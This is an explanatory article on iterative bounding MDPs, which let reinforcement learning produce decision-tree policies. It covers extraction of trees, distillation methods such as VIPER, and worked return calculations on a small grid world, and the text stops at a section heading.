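# Iterative bounding MDPs: building decision-tree policies by reinforcement learning

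## What is a decision-tree policy, and why train one by reinforcement learning?

An iterative bounding Markov decision process (IBMDP) is a version of a control task in which a learning agent must ask yes-or-no questions about its situation before it acts. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) introduced it so that learning methods that rely on neural networks could produce a decision tree, which a person can read and a computer can check. IBMDPs bring together reinforcement learning and decision trees, two older subjects that are hard to combine.

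### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent, the program that makes the decisions, learns by trial and error. Its task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, normally a little below 1. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the tasks considered here, a state is a list of numbers called features. CartPole, a common benchmark, has four features: the position and velocity of a cart, and the angle and angular velocity of a pole balanced on it. The agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling.

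A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Under a given policy, the value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. An agent that knows the best policy's Q-function can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

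Q-learning estimates that function from experience. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little way towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The target is "bootstrapped": it contains the algorithm's own current estimate of what the next state is worth. (Several of the changes that IBMDPs force on standard algorithms concern this one line.) A deep Q-network, or DQN, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of estimates.

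Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the return. An actor-critic method adds a second model, the critic, whose value estimates are used to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular actor-critic method that keeps each update small. It uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the favourable direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective.

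### Trees as policies

In a decision-tree policy, each internal node holds a test of the form "feature i is at most v", and each leaf holds an action. In each state, the agent starts at the root, follows the branch that matches the result of each test, and takes the action at the leaf it reaches. The depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path. The node count usually includes both tests and leaves, though some papers count only the tests. A tree of depth D has at most 2ᴰ leaves and 2ᴰ − 1 tests, so depth 3 allows up to 8 leaves and 7 tests.

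*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives a small example. An agent can move in four directions on a two-by-two grid, and only actions taken in the bottom-right cell earn a reward. The horizontal coordinate x runs from 0 to 2. A decision tree with a single test sends the agent right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. This tree takes the agent from any cell to the bottom-right cell by a shortest route, so no larger tree can do better.

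Topin and colleagues explain why such trees are readable using two terms from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A model is "simulatable" if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and "decomposable" if each part makes sense on its own. A small tree is both, provided that its features mean something to the reader, but a large tree is no longer simulatable. The size limit is partly a matter of taste. Vos and Verwer, in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, use depth 3 and admit that the limit is debatable. For a robot crossing a 5×5×5 grid, a tool that copies an optimal policy exactly produced a tree with 68 tests, which they consider very hard for people to understand, while a tree with 7 tests performed equally well.

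*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) repeats Lipton's warning that a compact neural network can be easier to read than a deep tree. Some tasks also seem to need a large tree. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 8 leaves are enough for a small grid game, but a harder version of CartPole, in which the agent must swing the pole up, needs at least 128 for a nearly optimal return.

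Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a policy has some property, can handle much larger trees than a human reader can. The tests on the path to a leaf define a box in the space of states, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in that box, so a verifier can check the boxes one at a time. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, computed how far a state in the Atari game Pong could shift before the policy changed its action. For a tree, this is the distance to the nearest box with a different action, and with a tree of 769 nodes the calculation took under 3 seconds for each of five states. They then tested the same states on a neural network, using Reluplex, a verifier built for such networks. Four states took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

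Larger trees do take longer to check. Another tree that played Pong just as well had 7,967 nodes, and the same check took 36 to 40 seconds. Size slows proofs about behaviour over time even more, because the verifier has to track whole sets of states through the task. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts from a box of possible starting states, cuts it along the borders of the leaves, applies each leaf's action to its own piece, and repeats the process on the results. If the tree has L leaves, each box can split into as many as L pieces at every step.

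Nor does a checkable policy have to pass the check. König and colleagues tested CartPole trees with nearly the maximum return and could not verify any of them as safe for the full 200 steps; one got through only 27. (Their method overestimates the set of reachable states, so it can fail a policy that is in fact safe.)

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show that a tree can be small enough to verify but far too large for a person to read. They verified drone-coordination policies as depth-15 trees with about 1,800 tests per drone. Increasing the depth to 20 raised the number of tests to about 4,200, made the process 71% slower, and improved the match with the original network by 0.4 percentage points. For human auditors, they recommend extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes.

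### Why gradient descent cannot choose the tests

A neural network can learn because a tiny change in any weight produces a tiny change in its output, and the derivative shows which way to move the weight. A decision tree's test, such as x ≤ 1, has no useful derivative. Shifting the threshold from 1 to 1.001 leaves almost every state on the same side, so the tree's output for those states does not change and the derivative is zero. When a state crosses the threshold, the output jumps, and there is no derivative at that point. Learning which feature to test is harder still, because there is no intermediate step between testing the cart's position and testing the pole's angle.

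Finding the best tree policy therefore means searching over discrete choices. *SPOT* (2025) describes this as a combinatorial problem on top of the usual difficulties of RL, and as NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Vos and Verwer estimate that a grid game with only 16 states and four actions allows about 10¹⁰ trees of depth 3.

Researchers have obtained decision-tree policies in two main ways. Distillation first trains an unrestricted expert, usually a neural network, and then fits a tree to the expert's actions. Direct learning optimises the return of the tree itself.

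### Copying an expert

The obvious way to distil an expert policy into a tree is to record the expert's states and actions and fit the tree to them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe a well-known flaw in this method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. One mistake can take the tree into states the expert never visited, where it has no training examples and so makes more mistakes. If the tree errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, the gap between its total reward and the expert's over a task of T steps can grow as fast as T²ε.

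Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the data where the learner actually goes:

1. Let the expert act, record its states and actions, and train a first learner on them.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there, and add the results to the data.
4. Train a new learner on all the data so far, and return to step 2.

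After a set number of rounds, DAgger keeps the learner that does best in validation. The extra loss now grows in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss.

VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, is the standard way to do this with trees. It follows the same loop but drops the assumption that all disagreements with the expert are equally bad. In CartPole a wrong push may hardly matter while the pole is nearly upright, and may lose everything when the pole is about to fall. VIPER gives each state the weight

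V(s) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between what the expert expects to earn from that state and what it would earn after the worst available action. In every round, once the new labels are in, VIPER draws a fresh training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and passes it to CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree greedily, one split at a time. Suppose the best action in one state is worth 100 and the worst is worth 10, while in another state the figures are 100 and 98. The first state will turn up 45 times as often, and the tree will spend its splits accordingly. The saving can be large. The 769-node Pong tree came from VIPER, and the 7,967-node tree with the same score came from DAgger without the weights.

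### Learning the tree directly

Direct methods differ mainly in how they work around the missing gradient. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a softened tree, whose tests are gradual and may mix several features, then converts it to hard tests, which can reduce performance. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), by Marton, Grams and colleagues, keeps the tests hard whenever the tree acts but computes gradients as if each test were smooth. As Kohler and colleagues point out, both approaches fix the tree's shape in advance, so the user has to guess how big it should be. Vos and Verwer solve the whole problem with an integer-programming solver, which can prove that a tree is the best of its size but needs a complete model of the MDP. Older methods, beginning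 with UTree in the 1990s, grow the tree leaf by leaf during learning, but they depend on their own internal data structures and cannot use a neural network.

Distillation turns the task into supervised learning, where good tree algorithms already exist. Topin and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning instead because the expert in distillation learns its policy with no limit on size, and such a policy may have no good small imitation. A tree that copies the expert faithfully grows to include details that may not increase reward. If a size limit prevents this growth, the tree copies the expert poorly, and a poor copy of an excellent policy can be far worse than a good simple policy.

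They built a test task around the second danger. A road has three lanes, one of which has no potholes but gives slightly less reward per unit of distance. The other two give full reward but have potholes, which carry a heavy penalty. An expert with unlimited capacity learns where the potholes are and weaves between the two higher-reward lanes. A tree with only a few leaves cannot store all those positions, so it will hit potholes if it weaves. It would do better to stay in the clean lane, but the expert has little reason to demonstrate this.

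The two-by-two grid shows the same mismatch. Once the agent is in the goal cell, all four moves are equally good, so an optimal expert may happen to go left there. That expert uses three different actions across the grid (right, down and left). A tree with one test has only two leaves, so it cannot copy the expert, even though a perfect one-test tree exists. Kohler and colleagues found that the way Q-learning broke ties between equally good actions strongly affected how often DAgger and VIPER recovered the perfect tree, although with random tie-breaking VIPER almost always did. Vos and Verwer point out that DAgger is guaranteed to perform optimally in the limit only if the student is as expressive as its teacher, and a small tree is not. How much this reduces performance on real tasks has to be measured.

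Topin and colleagues wanted a direct method that could still use any neural network and, with some changes, existing RL algorithms. Their solution is to treat each test as an action, like moving or pushing a cart, rather than as a parameter. In the grid, the agent would begin each turn with no information about its position. It could test whether x ≤ 1, usually for a small penalty, and would receive only the result. It could then run another test or move, and moving would erase the results so far. Ordinary RL can learn which tests are worth running because it already learns to choose actions for later reward. Since the agent's choices depend only on the results it has received, anyone can write them out as a decision tree, with the tests as internal nodes and the moves as leaves, and then discard the neural network.

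## How does an iterative bounding MDP turn building a tree into taking actions?

An IBMDP wraps an existing task, the base MDP, and adds a record of what the agent has found out about the current state and a set of actions for finding out more. Topin and colleagues define it for any base MDP whose state is a list of n features, each with a known lower and upper limit. For simplicity, they rescale every feature to the range 0 to 1.

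Some features, such as the velocities in CartPole, can in principle take any value, so Topin and colleagues set CartPole's limits by hand: −2 to 2 for the cart's position and velocity, −0.14 to 0.14 for the pole's angle, and −1.4 to 1.4 for its angular velocity. A value outside these limits causes no problem, since it falls above or below every threshold the agent can choose. But when they widened the limits to −10 to 10 for all four features, PPO produced deeper trees, presumably because the agent needed more queries to reach the narrow range that matters for balancing.

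### States, actions and rewards

A state of the IBMDP consists of the base state and two bounds for each feature, a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound hᵢ:

(s₁, …, sₙ, l₁, …, lₙ, h₁, …, hₙ)

That makes 3n numbers, or 12 in CartPole. Before the agent has tested any feature, every lower bound is 0 and every upper bound is 1. These widest bounds are called the root observation because they correspond to the root of the tree.

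The agent can take any action of the original task (a base action) or make a query. A query is a pair (c, v), where c is a feature and v is a number between 0 and 1. The number v is not itself the threshold. It marks a position between the current bounds on c, with 0 at the lower bound and 1 at the upper one, so the threshold is

t = l + v(h − l),

where l and h are the current bounds on c. The wrapper then compares the true value of the feature with t:

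- If the value is at most t, the new upper bound is min(h, t), and the lower bound stays the same.
- If the value is greater than t, the new lower bound is max(l, t), and the upper bound stays the same.

A query doesn't change the base state or the bounds on the other features, so the pole doesn't fall while the agent is making queries.

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, give an example with a feature whose true value is 0.23. A query with v = 0.5 compares it with 0.5 and narrows the bounds from 0–1 to 0–0.5. If the agent repeated the query, the threshold would now be 0.25 and the bounds would shrink to 0–0.25. A third repeat would compare 0.23 with 0.125 and raise the lower bound, leaving 0.125–0.25. (Anyone implementing this should use the 2021 rule given above. The rule in the text of the 2023 paper swaps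 the two bounds, although its worked example is right, and an appendix to the 2026 paper leaves the lower bound out of the threshold formula.)

A base action changes the base state with the same probabilities as in the base MDP. It also resets all the bounds to 0 and 1, so the agent starts again from the root observation.

The agent receives the usual reward for a base action and a fixed reward ζ for a query, whatever the query's result. Topin and colleagues describe ζ as a small penalty and mostly set it to −0.01, though they used 0 for DQN and PPO on the pothole road. Later researchers also tried positive values.

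An IBMDP also has two discount factors. The base MDP's own factor, γ_b, applies after a base action, and a separate one, γ_w, applies after a query. They are separate because queries take up steps in the IBMDP but no time in the original task. Suppose an agent makes one query before each move, and a single factor of 0.99 applies to every step. Each further move then multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.99², or about 0.98, instead of the original task's 0.99. With two queries per move, the multiplier is about 0.97. A single factor therefore implicitly penalizes long paths through the tree. If γ_w = 1 and ζ = 0, queries carry no penalty, and a policy's return in the IBMDP equals its tree's return in the base MDP. Topin and colleagues treat γ_w as a second penalty on tree size, alongside ζ, while the later papers by Kohler and colleagues use one factor for both kinds of action.

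Each episode starts with the root observation and a base state drawn from the original task's starting distribution. The episode ends only when a base action ends the original task.

The wrapper doesn't require a model of the base task. It reads the current features, does one comparison per query, tracks the bounds, and passes base actions to the original environment. Kohler and colleagues emphasized this in 2026 because two papers had stated that the method needs full knowledge of the IBMDP. They think this misunderstanding helps explain why other researchers often leave the method out of their comparisons.

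### Two ways to offer thresholds

The simpler format gives the agent a fixed set of n × p queries, because v can take p evenly spaced values, from 1/(p + 1) to p/(p + 1), for each of the n features. With p = 3, CartPole has 12 queries and two pushes, for a total of 14 actions.

Because the values are fractions of the current interval, a short list of them can still reach fine thresholds, but this takes extra queries. With p = 1, the agent can only cut the interval in half. It can test a feature against 0.5 straight away, but it can test against 0.25 only after learning that the feature is at most 0.5, and it can never test against exactly 0.3. The list of values therefore limits which trees the agent can build. Kohler and colleagues include the choice of good candidate queries among the limitations of IBMDPs that they did not study.

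Allowing more cuts per feature can make learning harder. On the pothole road, Topin and colleagues found that PPO had difficulty learning a good policy with p = 10, and they settled on p = 3. In PrereqWorld, a simulated production task in which every feature is either 0 or 1, they used p = 1 because a single cut at 0.5 separates the two values.

In the other format, the agent picks a feature and then any v between 0 and 1, so the threshold can fall anywhere. There are only n queries, one per feature. Researchers call this a parameterised action space, meaning a small set of discrete choices, some of which have continuous settings.

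Unlike the fixed menu, this format also lets the base task have continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints. The wrapper adds one base action whose settings are those torques, so each leaf of the tree holds a fixed list of numbers. If the base actions are discrete, each becomes a choice with no settings. Topin and colleagues describe this format but ran all their experiments with the fixed menu.

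### One episode in the grid world

In the two-by-two grid of Kohler and colleagues, the agent's position is the centre of its cell, so the top-left cell is (0.5, 1.5) and the goal cell, at the bottom right, is (1.5, 0.5). Each action taken in the goal cell earns a reward of 1. The iterative bounding MDP adds two queries, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, to the agent's four moves.

Suppose the agent starts at the top left and follows the best one-test tree, which goes right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise.

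| Step | True position | Bounds on x | Bounds on y | Place in the tree | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 1.5), top left | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | root | query x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 1 | (0.5, 1.5), top left | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | "true" leaf | move right | 0 |
| 2 | (1.5, 1.5), top right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | root | query x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 3 | (1.5, 1.5), top right | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | "false" leaf | move down | 0 |
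| 4 | (1.5, 0.5), goal | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | root | query x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 5 | (1.5, 0.5), goal | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | "false" leaf | move down | 1 |

Steps 4 and 5 then repeat, because moving down in the goal cell leaves the agent where it is.

The policy's only input is the two columns of bounds. At step 1, the bounds place the agent in the left half of the grid, in either the top-left or the bottom-left cell. The policy doesn't need to distinguish between them because moving right is a good choice in both. At step 3, the bounds cover the top-right cell and the goal, and moving down is a good choice in both.

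The agent is in a different cell at steps 0, 2 and 4, but the bounds are identical, so the policy must take the same action each time, as a decision tree would. The six IBMDP steps correspond to three decisions in the original task, each following one path from the root to a leaf.

*Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) illustrates the same correspondence with a task in which the agent labels data points. A single trip shows only one path through the tree, so getting the whole tree requires knowing what the policy would have done after every other possible result.

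### Reading the tree off the policy

Topin and colleagues give a short recursive procedure that does this. It takes a policy and a set of bounds and returns the part of the tree that begins at those bounds.

1. Give the bounds to the policy and note the action it selects.
2. If this is a base action, return a leaf holding that action. This part of the tree is finished.
3. Otherwise the action is a query. Split it into its feature c and its fraction v.
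4. Convert v into a threshold t with the formula above, using the current bounds on c.
5. Make two copies of the bounds. In the left copy, set the upper bound on c to t. In the right copy, set the lower bound on c to t.
6. Run the whole procedure on the left copy to get the left child.
7. Run it on the right copy to get the right child.
8. Return an internal node with the test c ≤ t and these two children.

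Starting the procedure from the root observation produces the complete tree.

The procedure takes three calls for the grid policy. It begins with bounds of 0 to 2 on both coordinates, and the policy selects the query on x with v = 1/2. Since v is a fraction of the interval, the threshold is 0 + ½ × (2 − 0) = 1. The left copy has bounds 0 to 1 on x, and the policy selects "right", which becomes a leaf. The right copy has bounds 1 to 2 on x, and the policy selects "down", which becomes the other leaf. The procedure then joins the two leaves under the test x ≤ 1, producing the tree that the agent was following in the table.

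Extraction calls the policy once for each node, so a full tree of depth 3 takes 15 calls. It never runs the original task or uses any data, and unlike distillation, it involves no fitting.

### Which policies are trees

The procedure calls the policy once at each set of bounds and treats the selected action as final. This is valid only if the bounds alone determine the action. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kohler and colleagues break this condition into three requirements: the policy must ignore the base state, not use earlier observations, and be deterministic.

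An IBMDP is itself an MDP, so standard RL will work on it, but an agent that can see the base state has no reason to make queries. In the grid, it would move right from the top-left cell and down from the top-right one, and if queries carry a penalty, it would never make any. It would make both moves at the root observation, so no single action could be assigned to the root of the tree. In a larger task, the action could depend on the base state in any way that a neural network can express, and the result would be an ordinary black-box policy.

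Topin and colleagues therefore mask the base state, so the policy receives only the bounds. Kohler and colleagues (2026) formally define the masked problem as an IBMDP in which the agent observes the bounds but not the base state. The mask applies only to the policy, and other parts of the training procedure can still use the base state.

A subtler problem is that an agent with memory can follow a policy that no single decision tree represents. At step 2 in the table, the agent queries x a second time, although it has just moved right from the left half of the grid and so must be in the right half. An agent that remembered its last move could query x once at the start, move right or down according to the result, and then move down on every later turn. This works from every cell, and if queries carry a penalty, it earns more than the one-test tree. But the agent now queries at the root observation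 on its first turn and moves down at the same observation on every later turn, whereas a tree always does the same thing at its root.

The harm comes only from memory that lasts beyond a base action. Remembering the queries made since the last base action would add no information, because under a deterministic policy the current bounds already determine those queries and their results.

A policy with memory can still be written as a set of trees. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state, such as a mouse in a maze that can see only the walls around it. The method starts with a finite-state controller, which consists of several memoryless policies and rules for switching between them. It turns each policy into a decision tree and does the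 same with the switching rules, without changing the behaviour. The grid agent with memory would need a one-test tree for its first move, a single leaf ("down") for all later moves, and a rule for switching from one to the other.

This form is harder to understand than a single tree. Azeem and colleagues could easily translate their trees into a few English sentences that described the policy completely, but those sentences were not an intuitive explanation. In one case, the rules had the agent start by moving south and later switch to east, then north, then west, and a person had to work out that the agent was going in circles.

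Randomness also breaks the correspondence. An agent in the grid could skip all queries and choose between "right" and "down" by tossing a coin. It would eventually reach the goal from any cell, and Kohler and colleagues (2026) calculate that for some values of ζ this policy earns more reward than any deterministic memoryless one. But the root observation would again have two actions. If the extraction procedure drew an action at random each time it called the policy, it could return a different tree on every run. An accurate description of the policy would be a stochastic decision tree, which has probabilities in its nodes. Kohler and colleagues have no objection to the performance of such trees, but they consider interpreting a stochastic policy an open problem and set it aside.

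This matters because PPO and other policy-gradient methods learn a probability for each action. To get a tree from such a policy, one first replaces it with a version that always takes the most probable action. The tree copies that version exactly, but it may behave differently from the stochastic policy that produced the training rewards.

### Policies that never stop querying

Extraction finishes a branch only when the policy selects a base action there, and the definition of an IBMDP doesn't require the policy ever to do so. When the thresholds are fractions of the current interval, the interval can always be split again. For example, a policy that always halves the interval for the pole's angular velocity will keep adding tests without reaching a leaf.

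Fixed thresholds can trap the agent in a shorter loop. Suppose the grid agent has already learned that x ≤ 1, and the policy selects the query x ≤ 1 again. The bounds do not change, so a deterministic policy without memory will keep selecting the same query forever.

An agent that only makes queries also makes no progress in the task itself. Queries leave the base state unchanged, and only a base action can end an episode, so the episode continues until something outside the IBMDP stops it. When Kohler and colleagues (2026) trained modified versions of DQN and PPO on CartPole, the most frequent results were policies that repeated one base action forever or one query forever.

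A policy can also perform normally in every episode and still contain an endless branch. Extraction follows both results of every query, including results that no state in the task would ever give. If the policy queries forever after one of those results, the fault will show up only when extraction fails to finish.

*Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms* solves this by requiring the policy to take a base action after M queries in a row. No path in the tree can therefore have more than M tests, so extraction always ends.

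### What the construction guarantees

If a policy meets the three requirements and extraction ends, the tree and the policy are the same function. For any base state, the tree makes the same comparisons as the agent, in the same order, and arrives at the same action. A distilled tree is not guaranteed to match its policy in this way. The match holds even for states that never came up in training, and it holds at every stage of training, so one can extract a tree halfway through and test it in the original task. Kohler and colleagues did this at regular intervals to measure progress.

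The guarantee does not cover the tree's size. If a policy makes a query and then takes the same action whatever the result, the extraction procedure keeps the useless test. It also keeps branches that no state can reach, where the actions are whatever the network outputs for bounds that never came up in training. Pruning these tests and branches afterwards would not change the agent's behaviour.

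It also doesn't cover how well the tree performs. For example, a policy for the grid could move right at the root observation and never make a query. This policy ignores the base state, has no memory and is deterministic. Extraction takes one call and returns a single leaf, "right". That tree copies the policy exactly, but it never reaches the goal from either cell in the top row.

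## What decides which tree earns the highest return?

Always moving right is a poor way to cross the grid, but in some IBMDPs a tree that does this earns a higher return than the tree that solves the task. Which tree earns more depends on four choices by the user: the query reward ζ, the discount on queries, the available thresholds and the depth limit. The grid is small enough to calculate the effects of the first two exactly.

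### The grid with one discount factor

Kohler and colleagues (2026) compared several policies for the grid, applying a discount factor of γ = 0.99 to every query and move. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the four cells. This example uses ζ = 0.5, so each query earns half as much as a move in the goal cell.

In the goal cell, the one-test tree collects ζ for the query and 1 for the move a step later, and then it is back where it began. Its value there, G, satisfies

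G = ζ + γ + γ²G, so G = (ζ + γ)/(1 − γ²) = 1.49/0.0199 = 74.87.

From the top-right or bottom-left cell, the agent reaches the goal in two steps: a query, then a move that earns nothing. The return is ζ + γ²G = 73.88. The top-left cell is one move further away, so its return is ζ + γ² × 73.88 = 72.91. The average return over the four starting cells is 73.89.

The same method gives the value of the other policies:

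- The single leaf "right" is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100 in the goal cell, 99 in the bottom-left cell, and nothing in the top row, where the agent pushes against the right-hand wall forever. The average is 49.75.
- The unbalanced depth-2 tree also tests y ≤ 1 when x ≤ 1, and so makes two queries in the left column and one in the right. Its values are 74.87 (goal), 73.88 (top right), 73.65 (bottom left) and 72.45 (top left), which average 73.71.
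- The balanced depth-2 tree makes both queries before every move. It is worth 66.50 in the goal cell, 65.52 in each neighbouring cell and 64.57 at the top left, for an average of 65.53.
- Endless querying is worth ζ/(1 − γ) = 50 everywhere.
- A random policy makes no queries and tosses a coin between right and down. Next to the goal, half of its moves hit a wall and leave it in place, so the value V there satisfies V = γ(½ × 100 + ½V), which gives 98.02. The top-left cell is worth γ × 98.02 = 97.04, and the average is 98.27.

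(These figures come from the state values because the appendix to the 2026 paper has slips in its formulas for the two depth-2 trees and the random policy. The formula for the balanced tree, for instance, leaves out part of the contribution of one starting cell and would give 49.15. The slips don't change which tree comes first at ζ = 0.5.)

Each of these values is linear in ζ, so it is easy to see where one policy overtakes another. The last column of the table applies the 2021 rule with γ_w = 1, so queries are not discounted.

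| Policy | One factor, ζ = 0.5 | One factor, any ζ | Queries not discounted, any ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single leaf | 49.75 | 49.75 | 49.75 |
| One-test tree | 73.89 | 48.76 + 50.25ζ | 99.00 + 100ζ |
| Unbalanced depth-2 tree | 73.71 | 48.40 + 50.62ζ | 99.00 + 100.75ζ |
| Balanced depth-2 tree | 65.53 | 32.03 + 67.00ζ | 99.00 + 200ζ |
| Endless querying | 50 | 100ζ | no finite value unless ζ = 0 |
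| Random: right or down | 98.27 | 98.27 | 98.27 |

With one factor, the one-test tree earns a higher return than the single leaf once ζ exceeds about 0.02. It remains the best finite tree until about 0.97, where the unbalanced tree overtakes it. Among all deterministic memoryless policies, it loses the lead slightly earlier, at about 0.96, to a policy that behaves sensibly in three cells and queries forever in the top-left one. From about 0.98, querying forever everywhere beats every finite tree.

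Kohler and colleagues say the one-test tree is optimal for ζ between 0 and 1. This range is exact in the limit as γ approaches 1, where only the average reward per step matters. That average is ½ for the single leaf, (1 + ζ)/2 for the one-test tree and ζ for endless querying. At γ = 0.99 the range is a little narrower, so the one-test tree is not quite optimal for a few of the 100 values of ζ in their benchmark.

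The random policy beats the one-test tree throughout this range because the agent cannot see its position without using steps to find out, and the random policy does not use steps this way.

### What a query costs

In the original task, the one-test tree earns a return of 99.00, about twice as much as the single leaf. In the IBMDP with one discount factor and ζ = 0, it earns 48.76, which is less than the single leaf. The tree behaves the same way in both cases, but in the IBMDP every other step is a query, so the agent collects the goal reward half as often.

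A short formula covers this case and most of the others. Suppose that carrying on with the current policy is worth V. If the agent first makes a query that tells it nothing useful, it receives ζ, and the rest of its return shrinks from V to γ_w V, where γ_w is the discount on queries. The query therefore costs

(1 − γ_w)V − ζ.

It is worth making only if the answer improves the later actions by more than that.

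With γ_w = 0.99, the first term is 1% of the return the agent still expects. On the grid, that can be almost a full unit of reward, about what a move in the goal cell earns, and a positive ζ is needed to offset it. This term is larger where the value is higher, so endless querying first becomes attractive in the top-left cell, which has the lowest value.

If ζ is too high, queries increase the return instead of reducing it. Kohler and colleagues therefore required in 2023 that ζ be lower than the highest reward in the base task, since otherwise a policy that never took a base action would always be optimal. They warned that RL algorithms can still end up with such a policy even when ζ meets this condition.

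### The grid without a discount on queries

Topin and colleagues gave queries a separate discount factor. If it is set to 1, each query adds ζ to the return from that point and does not discount later rewards. None of the papers works out the grid under this rule, but the calculation is short. A tree's return is its return in the original task plus ζ times the discounted number of queries, where the discount on each query depends only on how many moves came before it.

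The one-test tree makes one query per move, and the discounted number of moves is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so its return is 99.00 + 100ζ. When ζ is negative, no other tree that makes queries can do better, because each makes at least one query per move and none reaches the goal faster. The only other candidate is a single leaf, which makes no queries and has a return of 49.75. The one-test tree is therefore the best tree for any ζ between about −0.49 and 0.

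This result is much more natural than the one for a single factor, because any moderate penalty for queries selects the right tree and the agent needs no positive reward for making them. At ζ = 0, the one-test tree ties with both depth-2 trees, so the return doesn't favour the smaller tree. Above 0, the agent can earn unlimited return by querying forever.

The random policy is also much easier to beat. It earns 98.27, so the one-test tree beats it when ζ is above about −0.007. At the usual 2021 penalty of −0.01, the tree earns 98.00, slightly less than the random policy.

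The 2026 grid benchmark used a single discount factor of 0.99, and its positive values of ζ make up for the discount. These values do not correspond to the small penalties in the 2021 paper, so the benchmark does not directly test the IBMDP with undiscounted queries. The conflict does not arise in the CartPole experiments by Topin and colleagues or in the reproduction by Kohler and colleagues, because both set every discount factor to 1 for DQN and PPO.

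### When the discount outweighs the penalty

Topin and colleagues set γ_w, the discount factor for queries, to 1 in every run with episodic control, which estimates Q-values from similar past experiences. In their DQN and PPO runs, they gave queries the same discount factor as base actions. This was 1 in CartPole and PrereqWorld but 0.99 on the pothole road, where ζ was 0.

With that setting, the best tree for the road is the single leaf "clean lane", although a larger tree could earn more on the road itself. The agent covers 50 units in about 67 moves of 0.75 units on average. Staying in the clean lane without any queries earns 90% of the distance, which is worth about 33 after discounting. A tree that avoids every pothole and earns the full distance with only one query per move would be worth less than 28 after discounting, because later rewards shrink by 0.99² per move.

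The published results fit this only in part. The PPO trees had an average depth of 1.04 and earned 45.39, close to the 45 of the clean lane. The DQN trees, trained with the same discounts, had an average depth of 5.36 and earned 46.92, a higher return on the road despite a worse result on the training objective. Episodic control, with γ_w = 1 and ζ = −0.01, produced trees with an average depth of 9.74 that earned 49.18. The algorithms differ in too many other ways for these results to isolate the effect of the discount, but a comparison of their tree sizes should take the discount into account.

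With a discount, an agent can even earn a higher return by stalling. In PrereqWorld, each production step gives a reward of −1 until the agent makes the goal item, and in the version with seven items a perfect policy scores −4. If both discount factors are 0.99 and ζ is −0.01, an agent that queries forever has a return of −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, which is better than making the item, unless something else ends the episode. V is negative here, so postponing it helps. The 2023 condition does not rule this out, because ζ is still below the highest base reward, 0. Topin and colleagues tried factors of 0.99 for PPO in this task and report that training was faster with 1.

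### ζ penalises long paths, not large trees

The penalty ζ applies only to queries the agent makes, so its effect depends on the average length of the paths through the tree, weighted by how often the agent follows them. The unbalanced tree has five nodes and the one-test tree has three, but with undiscounted queries their returns differ by only 0.75ζ. This is because the agent uses the longer branch for at most its first two moves, then stays in the goal cell and makes one query per move.

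A branch for rare situations can therefore grow large while barely lowering the return, and a branch that no state reaches doesn't lower it at all. This measure is reasonable for a reader who wants to follow individual decisions, but less useful for one who wants to understand the whole tree at once. Kohler and colleagues draw the same distinction between short paths and small total size in their work on classification trees.

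The effect of ζ also depends on its size relative to the task's rewards. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step, up to 200. With ζ = −0.01, a depth-2 tree that makes two queries before every push loses 4 points over a full episode. Dropping one of the two queries saves 2 points, so the second query raises the return if it keeps the pole up for three more steps. A penalty this small removes useless queries but hardly limits the size of a useful tree.

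No general rule links a value of ζ to a given tree size. The 2026 paper lists choosing ζ for a desired trade-off among its open problems. In their classification experiments, Kohler and colleagues trained with a range of values and compared the resulting trees.

### Thresholds

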